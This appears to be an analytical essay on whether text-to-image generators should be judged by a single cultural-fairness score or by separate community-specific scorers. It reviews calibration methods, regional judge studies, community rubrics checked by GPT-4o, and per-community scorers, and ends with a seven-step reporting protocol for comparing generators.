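A metric that matched the judgments of people in Canada and Iran equally well would still give each picture a single number. Some researchers want to keep a common score and correct its known faults. Others would replace it with several scores, each reflecting the judgments of a specific group, or with discussion among the people in those groups.

### Why anyone wants a common score

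Comparing generators takes many human ratings. If ten generators each produce four pictures for 1,000 prompts, there are 40,000 pictures to rate. Three ratings per picture come to 120,000, eleven times as many as Nayak and colleagues collected, and a new version of any generator needs new ratings. The culturally trained scorer in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* would score the same pictures in a little over two hours.

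A common score doesn't require each culture to have one correct picture. The developers of that scorer aim for plausibility, which means that several different pictures can suit a prompt and the scorer only has to separate them from pictures with clear mistakes. This would answer much of the objection about traditional and modern dress in Pakistan.

Their training method doesn't fully match the definition, though. Because the developers dropped the pairs with the closest ratings, the scorer never learns from two different pictures that people found equally good. They could have kept those pairs and used this penalty, where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function:

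loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The penalty is smallest when d is 0, so it would teach the scorer to rate both pictures alike.

### Subtracting a measured bias

The most explicit repair is invariance-calibrated scoring, which Agarwal and colleagues propose in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*. It uses their measurements of how much a score S moves after an irrelevant change, such as an added adjective. The corrected score is

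S − λ × Σ w × Δ

Here Δ is the median size of the movement within one family of changes, w is the family's weight and λ sets the overall strength. The chosen λ was the smallest that substantially reduced the movements while keeping the correlation with two other caption scorers, UMIC and FLEUR, within 0.01 of its original value. For CLIPScore, λ was about 0.45.

The correction reduced the cultural shift from 3.4% to 2.2% and the shift caused by "cheap" and "expensive" from 4.8% to 3.0%. The risk that moving an object reverses the order of two systems with close scores fell from 36% to 15%.

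The printed formula doesn't explain the cultural improvement, however. Since Δ is never negative, the formula lowers every score, so it can bring "African bed" closer to "bed" only by taking more from "bed". The median shifts on COCO suggest the opposite. Starting from the neutral caption, the seven cultural adjectives move the score by a median of 3.5% of its value. Starting from the "African" caption, a switch to the neutral wording or one of the other six adjectives moves it by a median of 6.2% of the neutral score. With all the weight on cultural words, the 7% gap would grow:

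7.0 + 0.45 × (6.2 − 3.5) = 8.2

If a correction kept the direction of each movement and pulled every score towards the scores for its alternative wordings, the gap would shrink to about 2.6%. Agarwal and colleagues may have computed something closer to this.

The method corrects only the sensitivities that someone has measured. The choice of λ also makes the result depend on UMIC and FLEUR, which themselves lower the score for "African" by 5.8% and 5.2%, respectively.

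Correcting the score for every measured penalty would still not help it detect the cultural errors it misses. The missing information has to come from a better model or from people.

### Agreement on likeness, disagreement on appeal

A common score makes the most sense for questions that people everywhere answer the same way. In the study by Hall and colleagues, judges in different regions agreed less about appeal than about similarity to a reference picture. They tended to agree on appeal when one picture was visibly worse made, but agreed less when both were good. They agreed least about pictures of Europe.

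This is weaker evidence of regional taste than it may seem, because only one judge per region saw each set of pictures. A disagreement between a Nigerian and an Italian could have been personal rather than regional.

Appeal wouldn't be a safe criterion even if everyone agreed on it. Judges tended to prefer new cars and colourful bags to rusty cars, dull pots and plain bags. If everyone prefers new cars, filtering by appeal will still remove images of the rusty cars that many people drive.

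Outsiders were also more willing than local judges to accept stereotypes, so Hall and colleagues recommend asking both groups, since a difference between their answers can reveal a stereotype. In a hypothetical case, 80% of outsiders and 30% of local judges accept a street of thatched huts as typical of Ghana, while 35% of outsiders and 75% of local judges accept a plain paved street. Averaging the two groups gives each picture 55%, which hides the disagreement.

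### Saying whose taste a score measures

Taylor and colleagues want to replace a universal beauty score with descriptive measures, which could cover particular visual cultures as well as photorealism. AVA, the photo-contest collection that supplied much of the training data for LAION's aesthetic predictor, already groups some of its pictures into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues also point to Hunyuan-DiT, a generator that Tencent designed to handle Chinese visual elements well. But they doubt companies will adopt descriptive measures, because a firm that presents its generator as the best has little reason to say it is best only for some purposes.

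Developers who use descriptive scores must still choose what to favour. A developer who filters pictures must decide how much photorealism to require, for example, but other people can then see that decision and argue with it. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "Chinese visual culture" to create a score for it.

Taylor and colleagues warn that repairing filters to let in more non-Western art can hurt the people included, because more of that art becomes training data. LAION's most selective set already draws heavily on independent artists and photographers, groups that have lost work to image generators. It also contains a disproportionate number of pictures whose captions mention women, and people use generators to make sexual images of women without their consent. If a Ghanaian weaver's photographs pass a fairer filter, they might help train a program that competes with her.

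This objection applies mainly to training generators. A developer can grade a generator with a scorer that recognises kente without training the generator on the weaver's photographs. The scorer still needs examples, but the developer can gather a small collection with permission.

### A country is too large a unit

*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* uses countries as a proxy for cultures, though it acknowledges that no country has a single unified culture. Participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators in South Asia, found that generators handled India's majority culture better than its regional celebrations. Rajwadi Holi, for example, did not render at all. A good average score for India could hide this failure.

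Qadri and colleagues saw the same problem among human judges. Their study of "thick" evaluation involved 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, judged the resulting pictures individually, and then discussed pictures in workshops of about four hours.

One participant explained that adding Muslim women may make pictures more diverse elsewhere, but that Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. A diverse set there would include non-Muslim women and Muslim women without hijabs. A participant in the Pakistani workshop described ten days of Nauroz celebrations in Skardu, with contests to see whose egg breaks. Another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. A judge from Lahore can therefore count as in-region for Pakistan while being an outsider to Skardu.

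Workshop participants disagreed for two reasons, which call for different treatment. Some people lacked a fact, as with Nauroz, and talking helped. A vote would have worked less well, because those who knew the fact could have been in the minority. Others wanted different things from a picture, which more information wouldn't settle. One participant wanted stray cats and electricity poles in street scenes, but expected ambassadors to prefer a cleaner image of the country.

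Country averages also depend on who is on the panel. In the data from Nayak and colleagues, the Chilean panel was 78% male and the Chinese panel was 68% female. Chilean women gave higher ratings than Chilean men, so equal numbers of each would have raised Chile's average for prompt match from about 0.71 to 0.74.

These facts count against national scores as well as a common one, since a score for Pakistan could impose the views of people in Lahore on people in Skardu. Researchers could keep dividing groups indefinitely, so they need a test for when to stop. They could, for example, split a group only if separate scores predict new members' ratings better than the shared score does.

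### Rubrics from lived experience

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to combine local knowledge with automatic scoring. They held hour-long workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Participants discussed pictures of two objects from their own community and listed what a good picture must show. The researchers turned these lists into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, and a picture had to meet every criterion to count as appropriate.

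The participants supplied details that GPT-4o, a language model, got wrong or left out. Its own rubric for a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing braille, included a visual display, which a blind person cannot use. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, omitted the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone.

Applying the rubrics automatically was less successful. GPT-4o checked 50 new pictures of each object, and a researcher who had run the relevant workshops checked the same pictures. The last two columns here follow from the reported rates:

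| Object | Appropriate, according to the researcher | GPT-4o agreed with the researcher | Agreement from always answering "inappropriate" | Appropriate among the pictures GPT-4o passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 76% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 26% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% | 36% |
| Kasavu sari | 12% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
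| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o's agreement ranged from 78% to 88%, but for four of the six objects a program that rejected every picture would have agreed more often. GPT-4o is still useful as a first filter. For instance, it raised the share of appropriate mridangams from 10% to 36%, so most of the drums it passed were still wrong. It did well on colour and badly on shape, with 98% agreement on whether a cane was white and 39% on whether braille cells were valid. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

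The rubrics also leave out disagreement. Participants gave conflicting judgments on 33% of the workshop pictures, and the researchers dropped disputed criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this could reproduce the dominant view. A developer could instead list each disputed criterion separately and report how many people wanted it.

Some criteria reflect what people want to see more than what is accurate. Braille notetakers can have either a braille or a QWERTY keyboard, but the blind participants preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, partly because such pictures support their case for public investment in accessible technology. A generator that always drew braille keyboards would please them but misrepresent the range of real devices. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore say whether it measures accuracy or preference.

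### One scorer for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) takes the plural approach furthest. It describes a separate scorer for each of three organisations, which serve people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States. Each organisation first collected 400 photographs that show its members as they wish to appear. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, for example, wanted pictures of blind people in education, to counter the belief that schooling them is pointless.

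The researchers wrote 100 prompts from each collection and used three generators to make a picture from each prompt. A leader chosen by the organisation rated the resulting 300 pictures from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a vision-language model for each community to predict the ratings. These models agreed with new ratings significantly better than CLIPScore or vision-language models without this training did. One community supplied fewer than 300 ratings, and its model was unreliable.

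Extending this to 2,000 communities would take 600,000 ratings, at 300 each. That is about as many as the choices used to train PickScore, so the number of ratings needn't be an obstacle. Collecting 800,000 carefully described photographs and holding 2,000 rounds of consultation would be harder.

The leaders had built consensus with members beforehand, and the researchers treat the leaders' ratings as each community's collective voice. Relying on one leader gives the community control over its image, but the leader's ratings alone can't show whether members still disagree. A scorer that matches the leader well may still fit some members badly.

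Separate scorers also need a rule for combining them whenever a developer has to choose one generator. In this invented example, three communities score three generators from 1 to 5:

| Generator | Community 1 | Community 2 | Community 3 | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| C | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

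A has the best average, B has the best lowest score, and C is the favourite of two of the three communities. Ranking by lowest score also depends on how strict each leader is. If Community 3's leader gave every generator one more point, the ranking by averages would stay the same, but A would overtake B on the lowest score.

A developer also has to decide which scorer applies to a picture. This is easy for a guide cane in Britain but hard for "a wedding" with no place named. Even the three people who labelled pictures by culture for Holtermann and colleagues agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55).

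The dispute narrows if different questions get different scores. A common score can check whether a picture contains a bicycle, and a rubric can check the shape of a particular drum. A single number is much harder to justify for a picture's appeal or the impression it leaves.

### A reporting protocol

Hall and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Taylor and colleagues all recommend changes to how scores are reported. Together with the problems above, their advice suggests this protocol for comparing generators:

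1. **Pair the prompts.** Use each prompt with and without the place name, and add a control with a neutral word of similar length. Report the average change within pairs and its confidence interval. If the scores have been corrected, publish the raw ones too.
2. **Use a threshold for objects.** Report the share of pictures whose Object-CLIPScore passes a fixed value, instead of the average score. Take Hall and colleagues' 0.21 to 0.25 as a guide, and check the value on real photographs from every region. Leave out Region-CLIPScore.
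3. **Ask both kinds of judge.** Show each picture to several in-region and several out-of-region judges, and report the two groups separately. Tell them whether to follow a definition or their own view, and whether they may look things up.
4. **Give results by country.** State the size, age, gender and home regions of each panel, and report smaller groups where there are enough judges. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in acceptance between two countries takes roughly 400 independent judgments from each.
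5. **Don't take a majority vote.** Publish the share of judges who gave each answer. If two of three judges accept every picture, a majority vote reports 100% acceptance although a third of the judgments were rejections.
6. **State the combining rule in advance.** Say whether the overall ranking uses the average, the lowest score or something else, and publish the separate scores beside it.
7. **Name the scorer's raters.** For PickScore, the entry would be "4,375 web users recruited through social media, countries unknown". For LAION's aesthetic predictor, it would be "voters on an English-language photo-contest site and about 300 AI enthusiasts, countries unknown".
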